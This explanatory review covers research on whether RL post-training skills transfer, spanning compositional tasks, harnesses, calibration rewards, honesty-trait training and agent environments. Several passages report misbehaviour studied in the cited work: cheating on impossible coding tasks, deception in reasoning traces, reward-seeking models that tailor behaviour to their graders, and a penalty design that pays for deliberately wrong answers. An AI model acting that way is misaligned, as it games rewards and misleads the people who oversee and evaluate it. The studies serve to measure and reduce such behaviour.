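Breaking a hard task into parts and training on each is appealing because short tasks are easier to check and reward. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using operations on data structures such as lists and search trees. In a single-step problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a composed problem, it would then delete the item at position 0, which gives [2, 4, 3], and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

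Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with RL on composed problems improved its performance on both composed problems and single steps, while RL on single steps helped little or not at all with composed problems. The gap was widest in tasks that require merging separate branches of work. The model was nearly perfect on the single steps of these tasks, but after single-step training its accuracy on the composed task quickly fell to almost zero as problems grew. Llama and OLMo models showed the same asymmetry on sequences of insertions and deletions, as did a small trial with software tools in which the model had to make one or several function calls.

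He and colleagues give a bound that helps explain this:

chance of failing the composed task ≤ coverage factor × average error in single-step practice

The coverage factor is found by taking each kind of step and dividing the expected number of times it comes up in a composed problem by its share of the practice. The largest of these ratios is the factor. For a ten-step task whose steps come up in the same proportions as in practice, the factor is 10. If the average error in practice is 1%, the model then fails at most 10% of the time. But if one kind of step makes up only 1% of practice and comes up once in every composed problem, the factor is 100 and the bound on failures rises to 100%. A model that always gets this step wrong and every other step right would score 99% in practice but solve none of the composed problems.

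A model can score well on individual operations and still do poorly when they are combined, for example when it must apply a string function to a string that earlier functions have lengthened. Training on composed problems exposes the model to these intermediate results.

The pattern is similar in mathematics. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each one above 69%, but the models rarely solved problems that required combining two of them.

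Researchers still disagree about how much composition a model must have seen before RL. In arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that RL on problems with three to five parts helped a great deal if SFT had included two-part examples. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, although the model had all the single skills. They note the tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model improved with RL despite having no composed examples in its fine-tuning. A likely reason is that the models started with different success rates. Yuan and colleagues trained on two-function problems, which their model could already solve given enough attempts, so RL had successes to reinforce. Problems with three to five parts may have been too hard for a model that had never seen two-part examples.

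Ma and Anand (2026) are more sceptical in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. In their program-writing tasks, a handful of SFT examples that allowed no shortcut taught the model composition, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts did not. RL preserved this ability but did not extend it to deeper compositions. RL may have added depth in the string problems but not in these tasks because the string problems specify which operations to combine, whereas here the model has to discover them.

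Longer problems are also only one kind of new combination. In *How does RL induce skill composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora point out that researchers often conflate composing skills with handling greater length. To separate the two, they sort Countdown solutions by the shape of the expression. The string task's accuracies by depth don't separate them, because each added function makes the problem both longer and more deeply nested.

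### Operations the model has not practised

He and colleagues also gave their models tasks that contain something new. After training on composed problems, the models improved only modestly on them.

One example is building a k-d tree, which stores points with several coordinates. An ordinary search tree compares single numbers and sends smaller ones to the left. A k-d tree compares the first coordinate at one level and the second at the next. A model that has mastered the ordinary tree can compare and descend, but its training never required it to switch coordinates at every level, as a k-d tree does.

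Other tasks presented familiar structures, such as trees and graphs, as stories about clinic appointments or travel between galaxies. In principle the operations are the same, but the model must first work out which structure the story describes. It could know every operation it needs and still fail to recognise when to use them, as people can with the tumour problem. Naming the hidden structure in the prompt would show whether the model had failed to recognise the structure or failed to use it.

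These results are consistent with a limit set by missing operations but don't prove one, because the new tasks may also be harder in other ways. A stronger test would teach the model only the missing operation, such as switching coordinates, and check whether the rest of its training then helps on the new tasks. The Countdown experiment comes closest to this test, since adding the game's operations turned complete failure into a useful gain.

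### Learning an algorithm that never worked before

RL can sometimes teach a model a procedure that it never completed before training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles based on the game Manufactoria, in which the player programs a factory to accept or reject robots according to the coloured tape they carry. The puzzles use a programming language invented for the study, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. One family of puzzles requires a program that accepts only the tapes containing a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

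Ordinary RL made no progress because it had no successes to reinforce. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding the share of test tapes that a program handled correctly. This score levelled off after about 100 steps with almost no program fully correct, but the few that were gave RL successes to reinforce. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%, or fewer than 8 of the 768 attempts in each step. Then it jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a sudden rise after a long plateau grokking.

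The model already knew how to program, and the prompt explains the language and its few commands. To find the new algorithm, the model had to learn how to combine those commands into a working program. Training first on another family of puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only if that family matched the target puzzles. Training on recognising repeated colour patterns led to near mastery, while equally difficult training on reading the colours as binary numbers did not. On a harder family, the model never found a complete solution, even with partial credit.

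To see how far such learning spreads, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The training covered six features separately, including gravity, rotating containers and moving containers. These are the shares of programs that passed every test, in percent:

| Test problems | After RL |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85 |
| Easy (one level up) | 50–75 |
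| Medium | 15–50 |
| Hard | below 10 |
| Two features combined | 60–70 |
| Special cases, such as perfectly periodic paths | near 0 |

The score on combined features was near zero before training, and the model had never practised combining them. This seems to contradict He and colleagues, whose models needed practice on combined tasks. Sun and colleagues explain that code composes structurally, so a program can include one module for gravity and another for the moving container. The computer also tracks the ball over time as it runs the program. In the data-structure tasks, the model had to track every intermediate state in its own text, and one mistake made the answer wrong.

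### Letting software do the combining

If a computer can store the intermediate results, a model may need to generalise less. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees and which tools it can use. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) argue in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that a good harness can split an unfamiliar task into calls that each look familiar to the model.

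The main example is the Recursive Language Model (RLM), which stores a long input outside the model, in a programming environment. A root model writes code that splits the input into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combines the replies. To count the spam in 1,000 messages, the code could send 20 batches of 50 and add up the results. For 10,000 messages it would need 200 batches, but each copy would still receive only 50 messages, and the root model's code would hardly change.

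Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B by RL on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With the RLM, performance on the long versions rose roughly in step with training performance. Without a harness, the model often did better in training but improved less on the long versions. Training gains also carried over most with the RLM in all three tests that changed the subject, such as from finding texts with a similar writing style to finding similar mathematics problems. A simpler harness that let the model write code but not call copies of itself did well when code alone could solve the task, but struggled when many pieces needed reading and judging.

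These pairs of tasks share a way of splitting up the work, and the researchers chose them for that reason. Eight harder benchmarks that did not share it with the training tasks gave these average scores:

| Set-up | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| RLM before training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| RLM after RL on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| RLM after RL on tasks built to match the benchmarks | 25.0 | 52.9 |

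The harness made the weaker model worse, and RL on short tasks only brought it back to its level without the harness. The stronger model gained 15.6 points from the harness before any training and 2.4 more from RL on the short tasks. Over half of the 15.6 points come from one benchmark, whose collection of about 456 million tokens is far too large for a model to read directly. The last row measures targeted practice more than transfer, because Claude Opus 5.5 designed the tasks after seeing separate examples from each benchmark.

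Even with the harness, models had to learn how to combine skills. SFT on worked examples of the matching tasks produced RLM-27B. Zhang and colleagues picked 87 problems that it solved 97.5% of the time and joined them in chains of four. At that rate it should have completed about 90% of the chains, but it completed 55% because it worked through all four problems in one growing record. Training it to hand the remaining problems to a fresh copy of itself raised the completion rate to 77.5%. The same training lowered the original Qwen3.8-27B's rate from 19.3% to 9.9%. That model solved the individual problems only 58% of the time, so it lacked the skills it needed to benefit from delegating.

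A model could also apply a learned way of splitting tasks to a task that needs a different one. Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, looked for this and found that the trained model never applied the wrong way of combining results more often than its base model did. One accuracy result suggested harm, but its size varied with the random seed. Hurley also mentions that Ben Burtenshaw reproduced the positive transfer with the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

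### A rule for predicting transfer, and the missing tests

These experiments suggest that practice at combining operations can help with new combinations, and perhaps with a new task, if the model can carry out every operation on the intermediate results. RL can teach a model to combine operations only if the model sometimes succeeds on a small combination or earns credit for partial success. Code and harnesses relax the first condition by handling intermediate results outside the model, but they don't supply an operation the model lacks.

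Yuan and colleagues use this idea to explain why mathematics, code and science gained more than logic puzzles from training in other domains in the Guru experiment. On their account, pretraining supplied most of the single operations needed for those three subjects, and RL in any domain taught the model to combine them. This makes the pretraining account more specific, but nobody tested beforehand whether the models could perform the single operations, so the explanation may be circular in the same way as Thorndike's theory.

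Avoiding that circularity outside artificial tasks would require listing the operations in advance. For a legal question, they might include finding the relevant rule, matching its conditions to the facts and checking for exceptions. An experimenter could measure how well a model performs each operation, train it to combine operations in mathematics, and predict which legal questions it should get better at answering. The controlled experiments on strings, biographies and data structures used models of at most 8 billion parameters and tasks with exact answers. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether RL could teach individual operations and how to combine them at the same time, without supervised training on the operations first.

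## Knowing one's own uncertainty, and being open about it

A model that can't carry out an operation it needs could at least recognise this and say so. To do that, it must estimate how likely it is to be right, which is a form of monitoring, and report that estimate honestly in its answer. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train models to give accurate confidence figures and to be honest in conversation, and have tested whether the effects extend to subjects outside the training.

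### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, for example, 70% should be correct. Here are 100 answers from an invented, overconfident model:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 |

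The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group of answers weighted by its size. Here it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.13.

A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. This model got 63 answers right, so stating 63% every time would have given it an ECE of zero. Another measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model that always states 63% scores 0.50, no better than a coin toss. The model in the table scores 0.59, so its confidence is slightly informative even though it is too high.

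### Rewarding an honest number

When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.6, whether it states its confidence as 60%, as 90% or not at all. Declining to answer gets 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for misplaced confidence:

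reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is known as the Brier score. With a stated confidence of 90%, the rewards are:

- Right answer: 1 − (0.9 − 1)² = 0.99
- Wrong answer: 0 − (0.9 − 0)² = −0.81

If the model's true chance of being right is 60%, stating 90% confidence gives an average reward of 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.27. Stating 100% gives 0.20, and stating 60% gives 0.36, the most any stated confidence can give. In general, a model that is right with probability p and states p gets an average reward of p². Since p² grows with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

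Not every penalty for misplaced confidence has this second property. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, can give a model a higher reward for answering wrong on purpose. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and honestly reports 50% confidence would average 0.5 + ln(0.5), or −0.19. It could get 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the squared penalty, the honest model would average 0.25.

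### Confidence outside the training questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the facts to be sure of an answer. They trained one copy with the usual right-or-wrong reward and another with the new reward, requiring the second to analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence after reasoning. They then tested both copies on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

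They also tried two other ways of getting a confidence figure from the first copy. One was the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. The other was a classifier, a second Qwen model trained to predict whether the first copy's answers were right. The last three columns are averages over the six other tests:

| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE | Other tests, accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
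|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated | 39.7 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated | 63.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, token probabilities | 63.0 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, classifier | 63.0 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Confidence-scored reward, stated | 62.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

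After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's stated confidence equals its error rate, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere. A model that always claimed 100% confidence would get exactly these figures. The model was never asked for its confidence during training, so this habit must be a side effect. The harm was modest because the base model was already very overconfident. On HotpotQA, the ECE even fell because the model was right more often.

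With the confidence-scored reward, accuracy on the other tests rose only about three points over the base model, so little skill at answering carried over. But the AUROC on those tests was 0.68, almost the same as on HotpotQA, so the model's learned ability to tell its stronger answers from its weaker ones did carry over to subjects it had not trained on.

In a new subject, the model could often still rank its answers by reliability, but its confidence percentages were less accurate. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 elsewhere. One would expect this if ranking depends on general signs of trouble, such as a gap in the reasoning, while the right percentage depends on how often those signs lead to errors in a particular subject.

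Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons for the transfer. Writing about uncertainty may help the model judge it, the model's confidence estimates have to keep adapting as it improves during training, and a model that both answers questions and judges its uncertainty can use the same internal information for both tasks. They did not test these explanations separately.

The method also worked on mathematics, where it reduced ECE to 0.10, from 0.26 under the right-or-wrong reward. In one version, the model first received SFT on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy outside mathematics fell considerably, possibly because of forgetting.

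### Honesty practised in health conversations

Stating a percentage is a narrow form of openness. In the OpenAI study *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models for broader traits, including truthfulness, humility about what one knows, metacognitive transparency (being able to explain one's thinking) and corrigibility (openness to correction).

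A language model wrote realistic conversations, each combining one of 15 traits with one of 12 domains, such as health, law or engineering. In one, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. Each conversation had its own scoring criteria, which in this case included clearly retracting the claim and not inventing new citations.

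The researchers replaced 5% of a standard RL training mix with these conversations. The comparison model started from the same point and trained with the same computing power, but only on the standard mix. On held-out conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the comparison model 0.406.

They also ran 53 tests built independently of the training data, with their own formats and graders. Some of the health tests used criteria written by physicians. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of the tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

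For a stricter test of transfer, they trained another model in which the 5% consisted only of health conversations, and tested it outside health. It beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests, with an average gain of 11.3 points. Four of the results, in percent (higher is better):

| Test outside health | Comparison model | Health-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 |
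| Avoiding deception in the reasoning trace | 59.5 | 66.3 |
| Questions about alignment | 94.0 | 98.3 |
| General misalignment | 84.0 | 87.7 |

The last difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The first is the most striking, because a conversation about medicine has almost nothing in common with a coding task that is impossible to pass without cheating. In the reverse direction, a model whose 5% left out health and science still improved on health tests.

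### Pressure, refusals and other explanations

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to talk the models out of their good behaviour. They put a description of a character before each conversation and averaged the scores on five health and mental-health tests:

| Character in the prompt | Comparison model | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Gives bad medical advice | 0.144 | 0.336 |
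| Gives harmful mental-health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Gives careful medical advice | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful characters did much less damage to the trait-trained model, while the careful one helped both models about equally. But the trait-trained model's training had included health conversations, so the result shows resistance to pressure within a trained domain rather than transfer to a new one. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice also did less damage to the trait-trained model, but the comparison model in that experiment had been through no RL at all, so ordinary RL might have given the same protection.

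More frequent refusals could explain some of the gains, since a model can pass many alignment tests by refusing. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time on these tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

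The gains were smaller on realistic material. On the 16 of the 53 tests that use data from real users' conversations, the average gain was 3.6 points, so the average over the other 37 must have been about 11.5. The model may have learned to behave well mainly in situations that look like tests, or there may have been less to improve in ordinary conversations.

The error bars reflect variation between test samples, not between training runs, so luck in a single run could have affected the results. The trait-trained model was also 7.1 points better at software engineering, which honesty doesn't obviously explain. But the model trained with only health conversations and the one trained with none also improved, which makes a lucky run a less likely explanation for the main result.

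Other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly, because OpenAI's training data and environments aren't public. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own version and published the code, data and trained models. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps of GRPO, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step, and updated only a small set of added weights. The model improved on the traits in held-out domains, scored higher on alignment benchmarks and resisted harmful personas in the prompt.

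The results were much weaker on two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough to teach these models much, and that the models had less room to improve. The size of the effect depends heavily on the starting model, as it did in the studies of mathematics training.

### How a trait becomes more common

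Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during RL. It is mainly meant to find the pressures that favour misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause.

A simplified equation, not Apollo's own, shows how selection of this kind works on a single prompt. Suppose that a fraction f of the model's attempts show a trait, and that each update multiplies an attempt's probability by 1 + s × (its reward − the average reward), where s sets the size of the update. Then:

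change in f = s × f × (1 − f) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

Suppose the model with a 60% chance of being right states 60% in a tenth of its attempts and 90% in the rest, and is equally accurate in both. Under the confidence-scored reward, the honest attempts average 0.36 and the others 0.27. With s = 1, one update increases the share of honest attempts by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.09, from 10% to 10.8%. Under the right-or-wrong reward, both kinds average 0.6, so the share stays at 10%.

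Stated doubt can also become rarer just because it tends to accompany failed attempts, as may have happened to backtracking on the logic puzzles. If attempts with low stated confidence succeed 40% of the time and the others 60%, then by the equation, the right-or-wrong reward reduces the share of low-confidence attempts from 10% to 8.2%. The model isn't necessarily less honest, since it may just be giving fewer wrong answers to doubt. Comparing attempts that give the same answer can separate these two explanations. Such attempts get the same right-or-wrong reward, so the reward puts no direct pressure on doubt stated after the answer.

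The factor f × (1 − f) is largest when half the attempts show the trait and zero when none do. At 95% it is only about a fifth of its maximum, which fits Samyani and Jozdien's suspicion that the newer models had little room to improve. Their other suspicion concerns the last factor, which would be small if the conversations were too easy or the scoring too coarse, because attempts with and without the trait would then earn about the same reward.

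A control experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained a model on the same conversations about hard choices but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the traits. On ten tests, this model showed no significant improvement over the comparison model, while rewarding the traits significantly improved results on seven. So the gains came from what the researchers rewarded, and the conversations alone were not enough.

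The equation covers only the prompts used in training. Training in health can reduce cheating in code only if behavior in both areas depends on some shared tendency inside the model. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for such a tendency by comparing 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests. If one tendency governed everything, a model that did well on one test should do well on the others. The average correlation between tests was 0.107, which is weak but more than chance would produce. Several narrower tendencies, each affecting results on some of the tests, seem more likely.

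### Self-knowledge or a manner of speaking

A model could become more modest in tone without knowing any more about its own reliability. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user whose eyes itch every spring wants a definite diagnosis. The comparison model says it is classic hay fever. The trait-trained model also names hay fever but adds that it can't diagnose the user for certain online. This answer is more responsible, but the model could add the same caveat to every diagnosis, in which case the caveat would carry no information about this one.

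A uniform drop in stated confidence also accounts for much of the improvement in Damani and colleagues' results. On HotpotQA, the average squared error of the stated confidence was 0.37 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.21 with the confidence-scored one. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have an error of 0.621 × 0.379, or about 0.24. Uniformly lower confidence could therefore achieve about 0.13 of the 0.16 improvement. The model also learned to state higher confidence when it was more likely to be right, since its AUROC was 0.69 and a uniform change in confidence would have left it at 0.50.

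The model that learned to express uncertainty may have partly learned to report information it already had. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward gave near-certain confidence every time, yet its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly better than the other model's stated confidence. This resembles the view that RL brings out existing abilities. On the other six tests, however, stated confidence did better than token probabilities (0.68 against 0.60), so writing about uncertainty may add something. The comparison is indirect because the two models gave different answers.

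A model's confidence can also be tested without knowing the right answer, by asking the same question several times. If the model answers "Paris" with 80% confidence in one attempt and "Lyon" with 80% in another, at least one of the numbers must be wrong. Damani and colleagues found fewer such contradictions with the confidence-scored reward, and steadier confidence across attempts that reached the same answer. A model that always stated 80% would be steady but would still contradict itself when its answers differed. Experimenters could also remove a paragraph needed to answer the question and see whether the model's confidence falls.

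The coding result is the best evidence that OpenAI's traits carried over in more than tone, because not cheating is a matter of behavior. But it shows honesty rather than self-knowledge, since a model can refuse to fake a result without being any better at predicting its own mistakes.

The model might also have learned what graders like. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that reasons about its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. Such a model would be open about its doubts in every subject where it predicted credit for doing so, and its scores would look like evidence that openness had transferred. Several leading models have reasoned explicitly about their graders during training without special prompting.

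*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeats a test for reward-seeking, devised by Apollo Research and OpenAI, on the open model Olmo 3. The experimenter takes versions of a model from different points in its RL training and fine-tunes each on invented documents that describe the preferences of its grader and of some other authority, such as users or the law. If RL has made the model a reward-seeker, later versions should follow the grader's preferences more often. vigji did not find this effect in Olmo 3, but that model's RL used automatically checked answers, so the result is weak evidence about training on criteria for honesty.

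Researchers could use the same kind of documents to teach a trait-trained model that its grader prefers confident answers. If the model then stopped admitting doubt, its openness would have depended on expecting credit for it. Self-knowledge needs a separate test, such as asking OpenAI's health-trained model to give its confidence, as a percentage, in its answers to legal or programming questions. If the training had only changed the model's tone, its average confidence would fall, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, would stay the same.

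## What agents carry from one environment to another

An agent acts, reads the result and acts again, sometimes for dozens of turns, whereas a model solving a mathematics problem writes one text and stops. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent reads a request for a product, types a search, compares the results and buys something. In ALFWorld, a household that exists only as text, the agent moves between rooms and gives commands such as "open fridge" and "take apple".

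An agent that moves from the shop to the household has to handle new commands and much shorter observations, and it needs different background knowledge, such as where people keep apples. The tasks also take a different number of steps, and mistakes add up over longer tasks, as they did with the nested string functions. Because all of this changes at once, a low score in the new environment doesn't show which change caused it.

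Training in one environment could give an agent tool and format habits, knowledge of the setting, or general conduct such as exploring, recovering from errors and finishing the task. A case from *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference. GPT-5.2, acting as a support agent for a computer shop, had to find all the November orders for a product. The search tool, which returns at most ten results, returned exactly ten, going back only to 18 November, and the model reported them as the full list. Calling the tool correctly is a format habit, and knowing how the shop stores its orders is knowledge of the setting. Suspecting that a list of exactly ten is incomplete is general conduct, and it would help with almost any search tool.

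### Habits tied to the interface

Renaming a command shows whether an agent has learned what the command does or only what to type. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) renamed WebShop's "click" command to "press" for agents trained by SFT on recorded runs. These agents kept typing "click", even though they were told that only "find" and "press" were valid. Untrained agents almost never made this mistake.

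RL could create the same problem because it reinforces whatever commands worked in training. One remedy is to vary the interface. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) pairs each training interface with an altered copy in which the agent can identify the right tool only from its description. A harness can also hide differences between environments by splitting an unfamiliar task into familiar calls, but the agent must still write commands that the environment accepts.

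### Gains in one study, losses in another

Two studies from 2026 trained agents in one environment at a time and tested them in others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Besides WebShop and ALFWorld, their environments were SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft) and BabyAI (a small grid world). These are the 7B model's scores in percent, with the training environment in bold:

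| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 | +3.1 |
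| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** | −3.2 |

Both models gained between 15 and 79 points in the environment they trained in, but only a little over 3 points on average elsewhere. For the 7B model, more than half of the net gain elsewhere came from tests in BabyAI, which lists the valid actions at every turn, so an agent needs to know little about the interface. Without those tests, the average gain was about 1.7 points.

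The largest gain was from SearchQA to WebShop, plausibly because the two tasks share operations such as searching. Xi and colleagues show a case in which the starting model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right product.

The largest loss came after training on BabyAI, when the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues think the model had come to depend on BabyAI's lists of valid actions, which WebShop doesn't provide. But the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%, while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2% to 4.5%. Dependence on lists may have hurt both models, but it doesn't explain why the 7B model got worse at WebShop and the 3B model got worse at ALFWorld.

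The other study found mostly losses. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study led from Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing game Sokoban and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so a fall there would have been impossible to see. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. One had a short run of RL in WebShop. The other learned by SFT from expert runs in SciWorld and from the model's own runs in ALFWorld and WebShop. These are the success rates for the SFT version, in percent:

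| RL training in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

All 12 scores outside the training environment fell. For the version without SFT, four of six scores fell, and the other two rose by at most 1.5 points.

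The two studies found opposite effects even for the same pair of environments. Training in ALFWorld raised the Qwen 7B model's WebShop score by 5.7 points but lowered the Llama models' scores by 7.8 and 19.2 points. This is probably because the Llama models had just practised in WebShop and could lose what they had learned there, while the Qwen models could still gain from learning to act in any environment. The same difference in starting points helped explain the conflicting results for mathematics.

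### Which training environments do less damage

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of a training environment that predict how well other skills survive. They measured the amount of information in each observation by its length in characters. They measured planning complexity by the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failed attempt as 50 steps. The last column below is the average loss in the other three environments, calculated from the table above:

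| Training environment | Characters per observation | Average steps | Average loss elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 |

Training on SciWorld and Sokoban, which both combine long observations with difficult planning, reduced performance in other environments the least. WebShop also has long observations, but its planning is easier, while ALFWorld has difficult planning but short observations.

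Realism and similar text seem to matter less. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve carrying and using objects in rooms, while Sokoban is an abstract puzzle. Yet the model scored 13.0% in SciWorld after training in Sokoban and 10.0% after training in ALFWorld. Both scores are below the starting score of 18.0%, so training in Sokoban did less harm than training in ALFWorld, though the paper describes this as stronger generalisation from Sokoban.

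Four environments are too few to establish a rule, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative. The measure of planning also reveals little about planning itself, because it counts failures as 50 steps and therefore ranks the four environments in exactly the order of the starting model's failure rates. A model trained in a hard environment might also lose less elsewhere simply because it learns less. To test this, the researchers trained a model in Sokoban for twice as long, which raised its gain there to about 68 points. It still kept its other skills better than models trained in WebShop or ALFWorld, so the amount learned doesn't explain the ranking.

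They then changed one property directly by adding irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training attempts. In ALFWorld, the text might mention that a wall is blue or that a monitor shows a shopping page. Compared with training without this text, 11 of 15 scores outside the training environments rose, three fell and one stayed the same, with an average gain of 2.8 points. Only one of the 15 was higher than before training, so the added text reduced the losses from training but produced little positive transfer.

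This is better evidence than the comparison of four environments because the task stayed the same. But the added text also made the observations more varied, and variety might help regardless of length. A shopping page inside ALFWorld would also give the model some exposure to one of the test environments.

### Practice beforehand, and reasoning aloud

SFT before RL helped preserve performance in the environments it covered. After RL in Sokoban, the WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without SFT, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. The SFT examples for WebShop and ALFWorld were the model's own attempts, including failures, so simply seeing how an environment responds may help the model retain what it knows about that environment.

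The effect reversed in Sokoban, which was not among the SFT examples. After RL in ALFWorld, the Sokoban score rose from 12.5% to 14.0% without SFT and fell from 14.1% to 9.8% with it. SFT may have made skills outside its examples more fragile, though Sokoban is the only test of this.

Agents can also learn about an environment without example solutions. *State2State* (2026) turns situations reached during exploration into goals that software can check. This practice generally improved later performance and showed promising transfer between environments, but only in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

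Letting the model reason before each action also helped preserve other skills. Liu and colleagues repeated the training with this reasoning switched off. After RL in ALFWorld, the SFT version scored 1.0% in WebShop without reasoning, compared with 30.5% with it. Scores were lower without reasoning in 13 of the 17 comparisons outside the training environments. In the training environments themselves, reasoning sometimes lowered scores. In Sokoban, the SFT version reached about 75% without reasoning and 50% with it.

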